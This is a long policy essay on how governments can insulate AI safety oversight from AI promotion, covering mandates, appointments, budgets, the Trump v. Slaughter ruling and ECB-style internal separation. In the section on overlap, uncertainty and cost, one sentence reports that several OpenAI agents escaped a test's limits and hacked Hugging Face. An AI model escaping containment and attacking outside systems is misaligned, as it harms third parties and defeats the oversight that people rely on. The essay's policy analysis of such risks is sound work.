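# How governments can keep AI safety oversight independent of AI promotion

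## What is to be separated, and the ways of doing it

Governments oversee artificial intelligence by testing AI systems, setting safety rules for them and enforcing those rules. They also promote it by funding research, courting investors, pressing companies and public offices to adopt it, and trying not to fall behind other countries. In many countries the same ministry does both, and sometimes the same office does. Insulation is any arrangement that keeps the goals of promotion from influencing decisions about oversight. It can range from a separate team on another floor to a regulator with its own statute, budget and board.

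In the United States, one agency carries out both AI oversight and AI promotion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests new AI models for the federal government. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it was also joining the Genesis Mission, a national programme to accelerate AI innovation. Combining the two becomes a problem when a safety finding would slow the innovation work and the same officials are responsible for both, though the arrangement is not improper in itself.

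Insulation is meant to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, or a government's interest in those firms, instead of the public. Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010), a law review article on designing regulators that resist capture, defines it more narrowly as responsiveness to the desires of the regulated industry. The wider definition suits AI better, because a government that wants national champions can pressure a testing body even if no firm asks it to. For example, a testing body might withhold a bad result for a domestic model because its minister is about to announce a data centre with the developer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers capture an especially pressing risk for any future AI regulator, given the leading firms' wealth, political power and increasingly assertive lobbying.

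Independence can be formal or actual. Formal independence is set by law, through rules on appointments, dismissal, budget and freedom from instructions. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires the national authorities that enforce it to exercise their powers independently and impartially. Actual independence is how far a body makes its own decisions in practice, without direction from ministers or firms. The US centre is an example of a body with little actual independence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November 2026 it had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research and its staff were reporting to the White House.

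### Why two goals in one body pull apart

Promotion can crowd out oversight even when no one is corrupt. Biber (2009) explains why in *Too Many Things to Do*, using the economics of delegation. A principal, such as a legislature or minister, gives an agent several tasks and rewards it based on what the principal can see.

When one office must both grow the AI industry and keep it safe, the first question is whether the two tasks help or hinder each other. If safety work made growth easier, the office would do plenty of it. But the tasks conflict when, for example, an extra month of testing delays a launch that the ministry has been counting on. Growth is also easier to measure than safety. A minister can count investment, start-ups and adoption within a year and announce the figures. There is no such figure for harm that the office prevented, and a year in which it stopped a disaster looks,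 from outside, much like a year in which no disaster was coming. Extra effort on growth therefore improves the office's record fairly reliably, while extra effort on safety may never show. Because budgets and careers depend on that record, ambitious staff learn within a few years to work on growth.

Biber concludes that agencies will systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and conflict with measurable ones, even when no firm has captured the agency. An agency will do this even if it agrees with its principal, as long as the principal cannot be sure of the agency's intentions and has to reward what is visible. Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which favoured timber production over conservation.

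The argument has limits. It comes from the study of private firms, where an employer can adjust pay to results, while a legislature has less precise tools, such as hostile hearings and budget cuts. An agency might also learn to measure the neglected goal, but Biber doubts that many will, since some goals are hard to measure and staff recruited for one mission tend to resist another. AI testing bodies are in a sense an attempt to do this, but their tests measure how a model behaves, and the harm that oversight averted remains invisible. A more serious limit is that the argument assumes safety and growth conflict. Anyone who thinks that people adopt AI faster when they trust it will see the two as helping each other, and much of the dispute over separation depends on who is right about that.

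The US government split its nuclear and offshore drilling regulators because of conflicts between development and safety. In aviation, it only rewrote the regulator's mandate, in 1996, to stress safety. In 2009, Biber could still cite a statute directing the regulator to encourage both the development and the safety of aviation.

### The instruments of insulation

The first thing to separate is the mandate. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, puts purpose among the earliest choices in building an AI institution and warns that institutions are difficult to change once they exist. A mandate may name safety alone, safety and promotion side by side, or safety together with a growth duty, which is a legal duty on a regulator to consider economic growth, innovation or competitiveness when it acts. Precise wording also helps, because, as Barkow observes, lobbying the agency cannot override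 a point the legislature has settled in clear terms unless the law changes.

Governments also have to decide where the oversight body sits. SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a memo from an American think tank, compares three options for a US body. A new standalone agency would gather expertise in one place but would take time and money to set up and might struggle to hire. An office in an existing department could use that department's staff and legal powers, at the risk that the department's older mission would narrow the office's view. An office under the president would be neutral between departments but could not regulate directly.

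Lawyers have focused mostly on the power to appoint and dismiss an agency's head. In US law as Barkow described it in 2010, an agency counts as independent if the president may remove its head only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Barkow sees some value in this protection, since a head whom the president cannot sack over a policy disagreement can push back with more confidence. But it does much less than its reputation suggests. Sacking even an unprotected official hurts a president politically, and protected officials mostly leave quietly when a president asks. The average presidential appointee leaves after about two years anyway, and the president then chooses a replacement.

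The power to appoint officials matters more than the power to dismiss them. According to Barkow, modern presidents vet candidates so thoroughly that they can usually predict how an appointee will decide, so they seldom need to dismiss one. Staggered terms on commissions delay a president's influence but don't prevent it. Historically, a new president from the other party gained a majority within about 14 months, though Bill Clinton and George W. Bush took 20 on average. Vacancies can also change who controls oversight. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that the US centre's director resigned after three months and that the head of NIST became acting director. Whatever the reason for the resignation, it put AI testing directly under the official who is also responsible for the agency's innovation programmes.

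Barkow argues more broadly that dismissal protection protects officials only from the president. Legislators can still threaten an agency's budget, and a regulated firm may still offer an official a job next year. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, went decades without a budget increase, even though its members have protection from dismissal and it may send its budget request to Congress without waiting for the White House.

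Whoever sets a body's budget can discipline it without giving it an order. If the budget request must pass through the president's budget office, the president holds that power. If it goes straight to the legislature, the power moves to legislators, whom firms also lobby. Compulsory industry fees avoid both problems, which is why Barkow rates them the more powerful option, but they can give industry influence over the regulator. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65 per cent of the US Food and Drug Administration's work. The agency negotiates the fees with industry for five years at a time and reports back to applicants on how it spent their money and whether it met its deadlines. The problem was worse in US banking, where banks could choose which agency supervised them, and two fee-funded agencies competed for them by overriding state consumer protection laws.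 A levy on AI developers would probably insulate a regulator only if the developers could neither negotiate the levy nor choose their regulator.

The right to give instructions is harder to define in law, because much instruction takes the form of coordination. Barkow cites an audit that found White House review had led to significant changes in eight of twelve draft rules, and a study that found nineteen White House offices involved to some degree in the environmental regulator's rule-making. The White House has also become involved in running the US AI centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to two White House officials, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier. The article gives the centre a new name,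 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Promotion can influence oversight through shared staff and information even when the two have separate lines of command. Few people understand advanced AI well, so governments use the same people for both. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and has no regulatory powers. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credits Leung with building the institute and with establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. This overlap shows that separating two teams achieves little if one person works in both, though it isn't evidence that any test result was distorted. Staff rules can also restrict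 what officials do next, and some US bodies bar members from working in the regulated industry for up to two years after they leave. Barkow supports such bars but notes that strict ones deter experts, and that governments may have to pay higher salaries to compensate.

The last method is review by courts, parliaments, expert boards or other agencies. Biber distinguishes an outside agency that may only comment on a decision from one that may block it; the power to block gets more compliance but causes delay and litigation. A veto over a promoting ministry strengthens a safety body, but Barkow argues that if the ministry holds the veto, the safety body's other protections become meaningless.

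The instruments therefore work as a set, and a determined lobby will exploit the absence of any one of them. Barkow, however, wrote about fields where organised pressure comes almost entirely from one side, and allows that other designs may suit fields where powerful interests oppose each other. Nicholas Bagley's *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow's article, objects that it leaves open what to do about an agency that firms have already captured, since Congress may take a very long time to rebuild one. This objection has less force for AI, where most of the bodies are only a few years old, but that advantage will not last if Stix is right that institutions become harder to change over time.

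### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

Governments combine these instruments in roughly five ways:

1. A unit in a promoting ministry. The minister who answers for growth also controls the unit's head, money and instructions.
2. A unit with internal walls, or functional separation. The two tasks stay in one organisation but have different staff, decision-makers and information.
3. A unit at the centre of government, under the president or prime minister, out of reach of any single promoting ministry.
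4. An independent regulator with a growth duty. It has its own head, budget and legal powers but must take growth into account.
5. An independent regulator with safety as its only duty.

The third place, the centre of government, is the most debatable. A unit there is outside the promoting ministry but close to the politicians with most at stake in the economy, and promotion may move there too. In July 2026 the British government abolished its technology department. According to its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moves to the Cabinet Office together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that other work on AI adoption went to the business department, so the change separated AISI from only some of the government's promotion of AI.

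| Body | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's science ministry | 1 | The ministry itself promotes AI and enforces the country's AI law |
| EU AI Office | 1, or 2 if its internal divisions count as walls | It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) and runs promotion programmes, inside the European Commission's digital department |
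| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1, moving towards 3 | It belongs to an agency of the Commerce Department, but staff report to the White House |
| AISI | 3 | It sits in the Cabinet Office and has no regulatory powers |

None of the four is an independent regulator, so evidence about the two strongest designs has to come mostly from other industries and from the national authorities under the AI Act.

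There are four positions on how far a government should separate oversight from promotion. Some people hold that only a separate regulator whose sole duty is safety can resist pressure to favor growth. Others would divide the functions within one body, which would separate the decisions while keeping scarce experts together. Defenders of the joint model would have the same people handle both oversight and promotion, because they believe that those who build up an industry know it best and that safety and adoption support each other. A fourth group accepts an independent regulator but wants the law to make it weigh growth, because they fear that a body that answers only for accidents will forbid too much.

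## The case for a separate regulator with safety as its only duty

If Biber is right, an office with two tasks will gradually favour the one whose results are easier to see. Supporters of a separate regulator conclude that the surest remedy is to give the regulator only the task of safety. It would test AI systems, set safety rules and enforce them, and other parts of government would handle investment and adoption.

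Supporters argue that a single duty is easier to audit. Suppose a regulator allows the release of a model that worried its own testers, and criminals then use the model to break into a hospital's computers. If the law requires the regulator both to protect the public and to support growth, its head can tell Parliament that the decision struck a balance, and it is very hard to show that the balance was wrong. If the law mentions only safety, Parliament can ask whether the test results justified the release. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights faced the harder question in February 2026, when it questioned three national regulators about AI. One of its stated aims was to learn how they were balancing safety against a new growth duty.

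This holds only to the extent that "safety" means one thing. Some supporters are mainly concerned about discrimination and privacy, and others about AI that escapes human control. A regulator responsible for all of these would again have several tasks, and Biber's argument would apply within it, because staff can count the complaints they close but not the catastrophes they prevent. An auditor could usefully check whether the regulator ran its tests, published the results and acted on them, but could not easily tell whether the public was any safer.

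Supporters also believe that a separate body can commit itself to unpopular decisions. A minister may sincerely promise in January to block unsafe models, and in October face a developer who is ready to launch one and build a data centre in a marginal constituency. Economists make a similar argument about central banks. A government that has promised low inflation will be tempted to break the promise before an election, so it does better to leave interest rates to officials who don't stand for election. Developers can foresee the minister's temptation too. If proper precautions cost a developer £20 million and a blocked launch would cost it £100 million, then on cost alone it will take the precautions only if it thinks the chance of being blocked without them is above one in five. If everyone expects the minister to give way, that chance is close to zero, and the developer has little financial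 reason to take the precautions. A regulator that gains nothing from the launch can make the threat of a block believable.

For that to work, the minister must not be able to get the same result another way, such as by sacking the regulator's head or cutting its budget. The regulator must also have the power to refuse. British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor stop a release they consider too risky, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), and developers deal with AISI voluntarily.

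The last argument is that the public should be able to see who is responsible. At least 13 British regulators have some remit over AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), and none of them works only on AI. Someone wrongly rejected for a job by an automated system may not know which regulator to complain to. The Australian Human Rights Commission says in *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023) that an independent AI Safety Commissioner could build public trust in the technology. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Holmes cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89 per cent supported an independent AI regulator. That figure measures support for independence, though, and people who want an independent regulator may still want it to consider jobs as well as safety.

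### Expertise, money and distance from firms

The case for a separate regulator assumes that it will have technical expertise. Even with a perfect mandate, a regulator without engineers would have to borrow testers from the ministry that promotes AI or rely on developers' own results. The ministry or the developers could then influence what the regulator learned and when, so legal separation would do little to make it independent.

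The expertise may not come by itself. Computer Weekly reports that the regulators who appeared before the human rights committee in February called for more money and closer cooperation, and warned that new legal powers alone would not be enough. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry* relays doubts about whether Ofcom, the communications regulator, has enough capacity for its online safety work, and raises the same concern about any future AI regulator. Many of the experts already in British government work at AISI, and a regulator that recruited them would weaken AISI unless it absorbed the whole institute.

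Moving a body out of a ministry doesn't remove its ties to industry. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, operates at arm's length from ministers. In 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at the AI developer Anthropic and intended to keep the chair. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who leads the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the Anthropic post as a global lobbying role and called holding both positions a clear conflict of interest. ARIA isn't a regulator, so the case shows only that arm's-length status doesn't itself prevent such ties and that other rules have to address them. But a safety regulator for advanced AI would deal with only a handful of firms, so it would probably need stricter rules than most regulators on outside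 jobs and on the jobs people take after leaving.

Supporters therefore need to ask for more than a separate statute that gives the regulator one duty. The regulator also needs secure funding, its own staff of testers, a legal right to examine models, and conflict-of-interest rules. Few proposals include all of these, and several would not even separate the regulator from a department that promotes AI.

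### British proposals

The most prominent British proposal is in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which followed an inquiry of more than a year. The committee wants Parliament to pass a law creating a single, independent AI oversight body. The body would monitor harms and risks, act as the central contact for anyone with a concern, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. It would operate within a system that bans the riskiest uses of AI and requires approval before anyone supplies or deploys other high-risk systems. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the committee would even prohibit very powerful systems that could evade human control, and would let the regulator pull systems off the market.

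The committee's reasons differ somewhat from the argument about conflicting goals. Its summary notes that the government has concentrated on the growth benefits of AI, but spends far more time on gaps: laws that cover the firms using AI but not the firms that build it, regulators who each see only one sector, and victims without a remedy. A new regulator could close those gaps with or without a growth duty. The committee also says that legislation should not burden businesses unjustifiably, which limits what Parliament may write but doesn't tell the regulator to pursue growth. Its plan is therefore compatible with a safety-only mandate but doesn't clearly amount to one, and it takes safety to mean human rights.

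*Data and Democracy*, a paper by Mackenzie-Gray Scott for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, calls for a public authority that is independent of both government and industry, has enough resources and a clear mandate, and answers to Parliament. Its powers would include blocking deployments and requiring audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). Answering to Parliament would matter because the government is itself a large user and promoter of AI, and the authority would oversee the public sector as well as companies. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has also asked for an independent AI office, as Bairbre Holmes reported in *‘Immediate, co-ordinated’ approach to AI needed across government*.

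Other designs would put the new body above the existing regulators and leave most enforcement with them. Lord Holmes's private bill would create a statutory AI Authority to coordinate regulators, find regulatory gaps and monitor risks that cut across sectors. He presents the bill partly as a way to strengthen innovation and investment, so the Authority would not be purely a safety body. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* describes a National AI Centre with more authority, which would convene the sector regulators, check that they had enough money for AI work, and fill the gaps itself. Regulators can easily ignore a coordinator that cannot overrule them.

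ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has gone furthest on powers and much less far on separation. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn AISI into a regulator with three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for developers whose models exceed 10^25 computing operations in total;
- a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that can run more than 10^17 operations per second;
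- an application licence for firms that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they add no significant new capability.

An AI Security Board, informed by a Scientific Advisory Group, would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut down a model. The proposal calls this regulator independent but places it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the main department for promoting AI. It does not specify who would appoint the board or fund it, so a minister could end up controlling both appointments and funding. AISI's later move to the Cabinet Office does not settle either question.

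ControlAI supports its plan by noting that the government has already promised to make AISI a statutory body, but that promise covered less than ControlAI proposes. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers wanted a legal footing that would strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers. Such a statute could protect the institute's existence without giving it the power to compel anyone.

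The group's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* relies on the Secretary of State to designate the suppliers of computing power it covers and to prescribe the precautions developers must take. It constrains the minister through detailed statute instead of creating a separate body. Before making rules on precautions, the minister must give Parliament a written assessment of the threats and of why the precautions are adequate, and must review that assessment at least every six months. Officials may use the information they collect from suppliers only for the purposes of the act, so a department could not lawfully pass it to colleagues working on industrial strategy. Developing superintelligence would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. These provisions leave less room for quiet concessions, but a government that preferred growth could still choose weak precautions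 and defend them to a friendly majority in Parliament.

*A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, an academic paper by Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues, proposes an EU agency to protect fundamental rights and ethical values. The Brussels think tank Bruegel has also argued for an EU agency. As with the British human rights committee, the single duty in both proposals would need careful drafting before an auditor could use it.

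### Canada's regulator inside the industry ministry

Canada came close to putting AI oversight under a minister whose main job was promotion, the arrangement that supporters of separation most dislike. Under its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022 as part of a larger bill, the industry minister would have chosen a senior official from the minister's own department as AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner would have enforced the law on the minister's behalf. The department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, exists largely to help the economy grow.

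Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, told parliamentarians that this was a mistake. According to the evidence on openparliament.ca, Bengio said that the department's innovation mission concerns growth through technology, while the government also has to manage harms, national security and foreign affairs. Bengio thought it healthier to keep the regulator out of any single ministry, but did not know how best to do so. This testimony is good evidence for separation but weaker evidence for a body with safety as its only duty, because someone who shares Bengio's concern that one mission would crowd out the others could just as well want a regulator with a broad mandate.

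Sam Andrey, of the policy institute The Dais, said in evidence on openparliament.ca that the planned regulator was too deeply embedded in the department. Andrey said Parliament could instead appoint the regulator's head directly or give the work to the existing Privacy Commissioner. At the very least, Andrey said, the cabinet should make the appointment, which would bring some rules and accountability. Andrey saw drawbacks in using the Privacy Commissioner, whose office has staff and experience but covers a narrower subject than the risks of AI. Andrey said the main difficulty for any regulator would be expertise, because AI will affect every part of the economy and the regulator would have to understand many industries in depth.

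The bill lapsed when Parliament ended its session in January 2025, so nobody knows whether the commissioner would have been lenient with industry. The bill's failure isn't evidence against the design either.

### American proposals and *Trump v. Slaughter*

In September 2023, US senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a new, independent oversight body in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It would license the developers of advanced models and keep a public database about them. Two years later, the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would instead give oversight to the Department of Energy.

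The 2025 bill would bar developers from putting an advanced model on the market until it met the programme's safety criteria (Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The department would have 90 days to set the programme up, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *S. 2938*). The department would also help to plan later measures, including standards, licensing and, if superintelligence seemed likely, options as drastic as nationalisation (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Congress had not passed the bill by February 2026, when AGORA archived the text (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

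Choosing the Energy Department has practical advantages, since it runs national laboratories with powerful computers and staff who hold security clearances. But it also leads the Genesis Mission, so the bill would put approval and promotion under one secretary. The department would also help design the permanent system, so it could recommend keeping the job itself. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from superintelligence, is sympathetic to the bill but objects in its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally.

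If Congress returned to the 2023 idea, it could no longer protect the new agency in the traditional way, by barring the president from dismissing its leaders without cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give members of the Federal Trade Commission this protection, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will any officer who wields it. An agency wields executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them in federal court.

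According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the Court's ruling exposes the heads of most independent agencies to dismissal at will. The Congressional Research Service is slightly more cautious, describing the protections at other commissions as on precarious legal footing. The Federal Reserve is the exception. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that on the same day, the justices ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, could stay in office while her case continued. They relied on the central bank's distinct historical tradition, which a new AI regulator would not have.

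The leaders of a body that only tested models and published the results might have a stronger claim to protection from dismissal by the president, since the body could not give orders to anyone. This is uncertain because the Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power. If the claim succeeded, Congress would face an awkward choice between an advisory body whose leaders are protected and an enforcement agency whose leaders the president can dismiss.

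How much supporters of separation have lost depends on how useful the protection from dismissal was. Barkow thought it was less useful than its reputation suggested, partly because presidents rarely needed to dismiss anyone. But President Trump has dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions since returning to office, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress still has some tools, since the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees and Congress can require a quorum before a commission acts, or a supermajority that includes members from the minority party. These tools make it harder for a commission to act, but a president who wants light oversight of AI is often content with a commission that does nothing, so they are a poor defence against promotion. They would work better if the law banned the release of advanced models until the regulator approved them, as the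 2025 bill does. Approval would then need a quorum and a vote from the minority party, and a paralysed commission would hold models back. If the paralysis lasted, developers would find it intolerable, and Congress might well repeal the ban.

The ruling rests on the American Constitution and does not bind other countries. The British Parliament can still limit the grounds for which a minister may dismiss a regulator's head. But it can later remove that limit by an ordinary vote, so a British regulator's protection depends more on the government's fear of embarrassment than on the courts.

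### Overlap, uncertainty, cost and democratic control

British ministers have mostly opposed a single regulator because AI has so many uses. In a Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd said that existing regulators understand their sectors, the risks to consumers and the competition between firms. She said a single AI regulator for legal services, for instance, would risk duplicating work and creating uncertainty. Lord Harper, a Conservative, wanted existing regulators to apply common principles balanced against their duties on growth. The Committee on Standards in Public Life recalls in its *AI follow up report* that the weight of expert evidence was against a new regulator when it first studied AI.

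In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Lord Holmes replies that several regulators who know their sectors but not AI look in practice like no competent regulator at all. A medicines regulator is better placed than a general AI body to judge software that recommends drug doses, but no sector regulator is responsible for the training of a general-purpose model that hospitals, banks and law firms will later use. The objection therefore applies mainly to a regulator for every use of AI, rather than one for the developers of the most capable models. The human rights committee's body would have a wide remit, so it would need clear rules on who leads when a complaint concerns both AI and, say, employment.

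Others think the science is too young to support enforceable rules. Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that AI safety is still an emerging concept and that researchers disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. A regulator that fixed its tests in law now might enforce the wrong ones for years. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* concludes that AISI should be an independent technical body that improves evaluation methods, rather than a regulator.

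Supporters answer that the law does not have to specify the tests. The human rights committee would put broad principles in statute and the detail in codes of practice that are quicker to change, according to Rijo. A regulator can also use some powers before the science is settled. For example, it can demand to see a model or require developers to report serious incidents without knowing which risk will matter most. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Onwurah wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Waiting for mature science would leave such reporting to the firms' goodwill, although banning a model does require better evidence than asking for information about it.

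A new agency would also cost money and, more seriously, take time to set up. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* summarises the worry that the government would fall behind in the meantime. Lord Harper warned against repeating the Online Safety Act and still debating the legislation in seven years' time. A government could reduce the delay by building on an existing body, as ControlAI would with AISI and the American senators would with the Energy Department, but a body inside a department usually answers to that department's minister and depends on its budget. A government could start this way and put a date for separation in the statute. A later government would then at least have to change the law to keep the regulator inside the department.

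The most serious objection is that how much risk to accept from AI is a political question, and the people who answer it should have to face voters. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the business department, lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment. Yet the committee also holds that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The American justices reasoned similarly about the president.

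Supporters can accept much of this. Parliament could decide which risks are unacceptable, and the regulator could decide whether a particular model poses them. But Parliament has not yet defined acceptable harm, and that gap comes first on the committee's list. Until Parliament does so, critics would be right that an independent regulator was making political choices and presenting them as technical ones.

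Governments will probably also want a way to overrule the regulator in an emergency. British monetary policy offers a precedent. The Treasury may direct the Bank of England on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but only by a formal order that lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. A similar rule for AI would let ministers allow a model's release over the regulator's objection, provided they did so openly and won a vote. The British government has so far not committed to any of these designs. The AI minister told the business committee in September that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions (Narayan, 2026).

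## The case for dividing functions inside one body

Some people accept Biber's account of how two tasks conflict but see no need for a second agency. They would rely on functional separation within one agency, so that officials who try to attract investors take no part in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

Supporters of dividing functions inside one body argue that a conflict of goals does its harm when somebody makes a decision. If the official who signs a safety decision gains nothing from growth, it matters much less that colleagues in the same organisation do. The organisation can then share resources that are expensive to duplicate and that a separate regulator would have to find for itself, such as powerful computers, secure rooms, lawyers and, above all, people who understand advanced AI.

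Moving oversight to a separate agency also does not remove the conflict between safety and promotion, because someone still has to decide whether more testing is worth a delay. Two agencies that disagree will take the question to the cabinet, where the minister for growth may well win. If one body held both functions, officials who know the technology could settle many of these disputes earlier.

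### Interest rates and bank supervision

Central banks have tried dividing functions inside one body for longer than anyone else, since many of them both set interest rates and supervise commercial banks. The two tasks can clash because raising rates to bring down inflation makes it harder for borrowers to repay their loans, which may cause a weak bank to fail. An official responsible for both tasks might keep rates too low to protect the banks, or might supervise the banks too leniently because higher rates are already hurting them.

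*Institutional Separation Between Supervisory and Monetary Agencies* (Goodhart and Schoenmaker, 1993) collects apparent cases in which the weakness of lenders affected monetary policy. One involved US savings and loan associations, which had financed long fixed-rate loans with short-term deposits. Many people also believe that Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve, came under pressure to change policy in 1982 partly because high and volatile rates threatened large banks. Such cases are hard to prove because the arguments took place inside the institutions.

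The two economists also doubted that every clash was about goals. An official who wants lower rates to protect banks may think that bank failures damage the economy more than a colleague's model predicts. AI officials could likewise disagree about facts, such as how much a month's delay would cost a developer. Separating them would then keep each side from correcting the other's mistakes.

Full separation can also lead to poor coordination. Goodhart and Schoenmaker describe a Danish case in which the central bank lent to a struggling bank and the separate supervisor then closed it, apparently without consulting the central bank. About half the countries they surveyed combined central banking and bank supervision, and half separated them. They found no overwhelming argument for either model.

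### How the European Central Bank divides the two tasks

In 2012 euro-area leaders agreed to involve the European Central Bank (ECB) in supervising banks. Senior policymakers, especially in Germany, warned that this would conflict with monetary policy, though Whelan (2012), in a note for the European Parliament, thought the arguments for separating the two functions were weak. Lawmakers gave the ECB the job but separated supervision from monetary policy within the bank.

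Article 25 of the European Union's *Regulation 1024/2013* (2013) contains the main rules for separating bank supervision from monetary policy at the European Central Bank (ECB). When the ECB supervises banks, it may pursue only the regulation's objectives, so it cannot treat a bank leniently to help its interest-rate policy. Supervisory staff must work separately from other staff and have their own reporting lines. The ECB must also publish its rules on how the two sides exchange information.

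The EU treaties make the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, the ECB's highest decision-making body, and an ordinary regulation could not change that. The people who set rates therefore also have the final say on supervision. Article 25 of the regulation requires them to hold separate meetings with separate agendas for the two tasks, and Article 26 makes their power over supervisory decisions harder to use.

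Under Article 26, a Supervisory Board plans and carries out supervision. Its members are a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and one representative from each participating country's supervisor. The chair serves a single five-year term, needs the European Parliament's approval and may not sit on the Governing Council. The four ECB representatives may not do work directly related to monetary policy. The vice-chair, however, comes from the Executive Board, which runs the ECB day to day and whose members sit on the Governing Council, so at least one person works on both supervision and monetary policy.

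Suppose supervisors conclude that a large bank needs more capital. The decision then goes through these steps:

1. A joint team of ECB and national supervisors prepares the case.
2. The Supervisory Board approves a complete draft decision by simple majority, and the bank has about two weeks to respond.
3. The draft goes to the Governing Council and takes effect unless the Council objects within ten working days, or within 48 hours in an emergency.
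4. If the Council objects, it must give its reasons in writing, and in particular any concerns about monetary policy.
5. National supervisors who disagree about the objection have five working days to ask the Supervisory Board to request mediation, under rules reproduced by the legal database Lexaris. A mediation panel with one member per participating country then decides by simple majority.

This non-objection procedure favours the supervisors, because their decisions stand if the Council does nothing. A governor who wanted to spare a bank would have to persuade colleagues to object and to put their reasons on record. The regulation does not forbid objections based on monetary policy, but it makes them hard to hide from others in the ECB.

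The number of decisions also discourages interference. The ECB took 2,549 supervisory decisions about particular banks in 2025. Heads of its work units took 1,395 of them under delegated powers, and the Governing Council adopted the other 1,154 by not objecting. The Supervisory Board's chair said in 2016 that the Council could not look into every detail and had to trust the board. This reliance on the board protects supervisors from rate-setters, but it also means the Council will catch few supervisory mistakes.

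An ECB decision sets out the rules on staff and information (EUR-Lex, 2014). Supervisory staff answer to the Supervisory Board's chair and vice-chair for their work, but to the Executive Board for administrative and personnel matters. One side can obtain the other's confidential information only by showing a need for it. Sharing assessments, policy recommendations or data that identify individual banks also requires the Executive Board's approval, while sharing anonymised data does not. Whoever receives the information must analyse it independently.

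In an emergency each side must pass on relevant information without delay. The ECB used this exception for a limited time in 2025 because of geopolitical tensions. In its decision, the ECB explains that it didn't separate the two sides completely because it wanted supervisors to benefit from its economic expertise and to avoid collecting the same data twice.

### The Bank of England's committees

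Britain has moved bank supervision out of its central bank and back again. The Bank of England supervised banks itself until the late 1990s. In 1997, the new Chancellor gave it control of interest rates and then decided to move all financial supervision to a separate Financial Services Authority (Goodhart, 1999, *Recent Developments in Central Banking*). After the financial crisis, Parliament returned bank supervision to the Bank. From 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority supervised banks as a subsidiary of the Bank with its own board, and in March 2017 it became part of the Bank itself.

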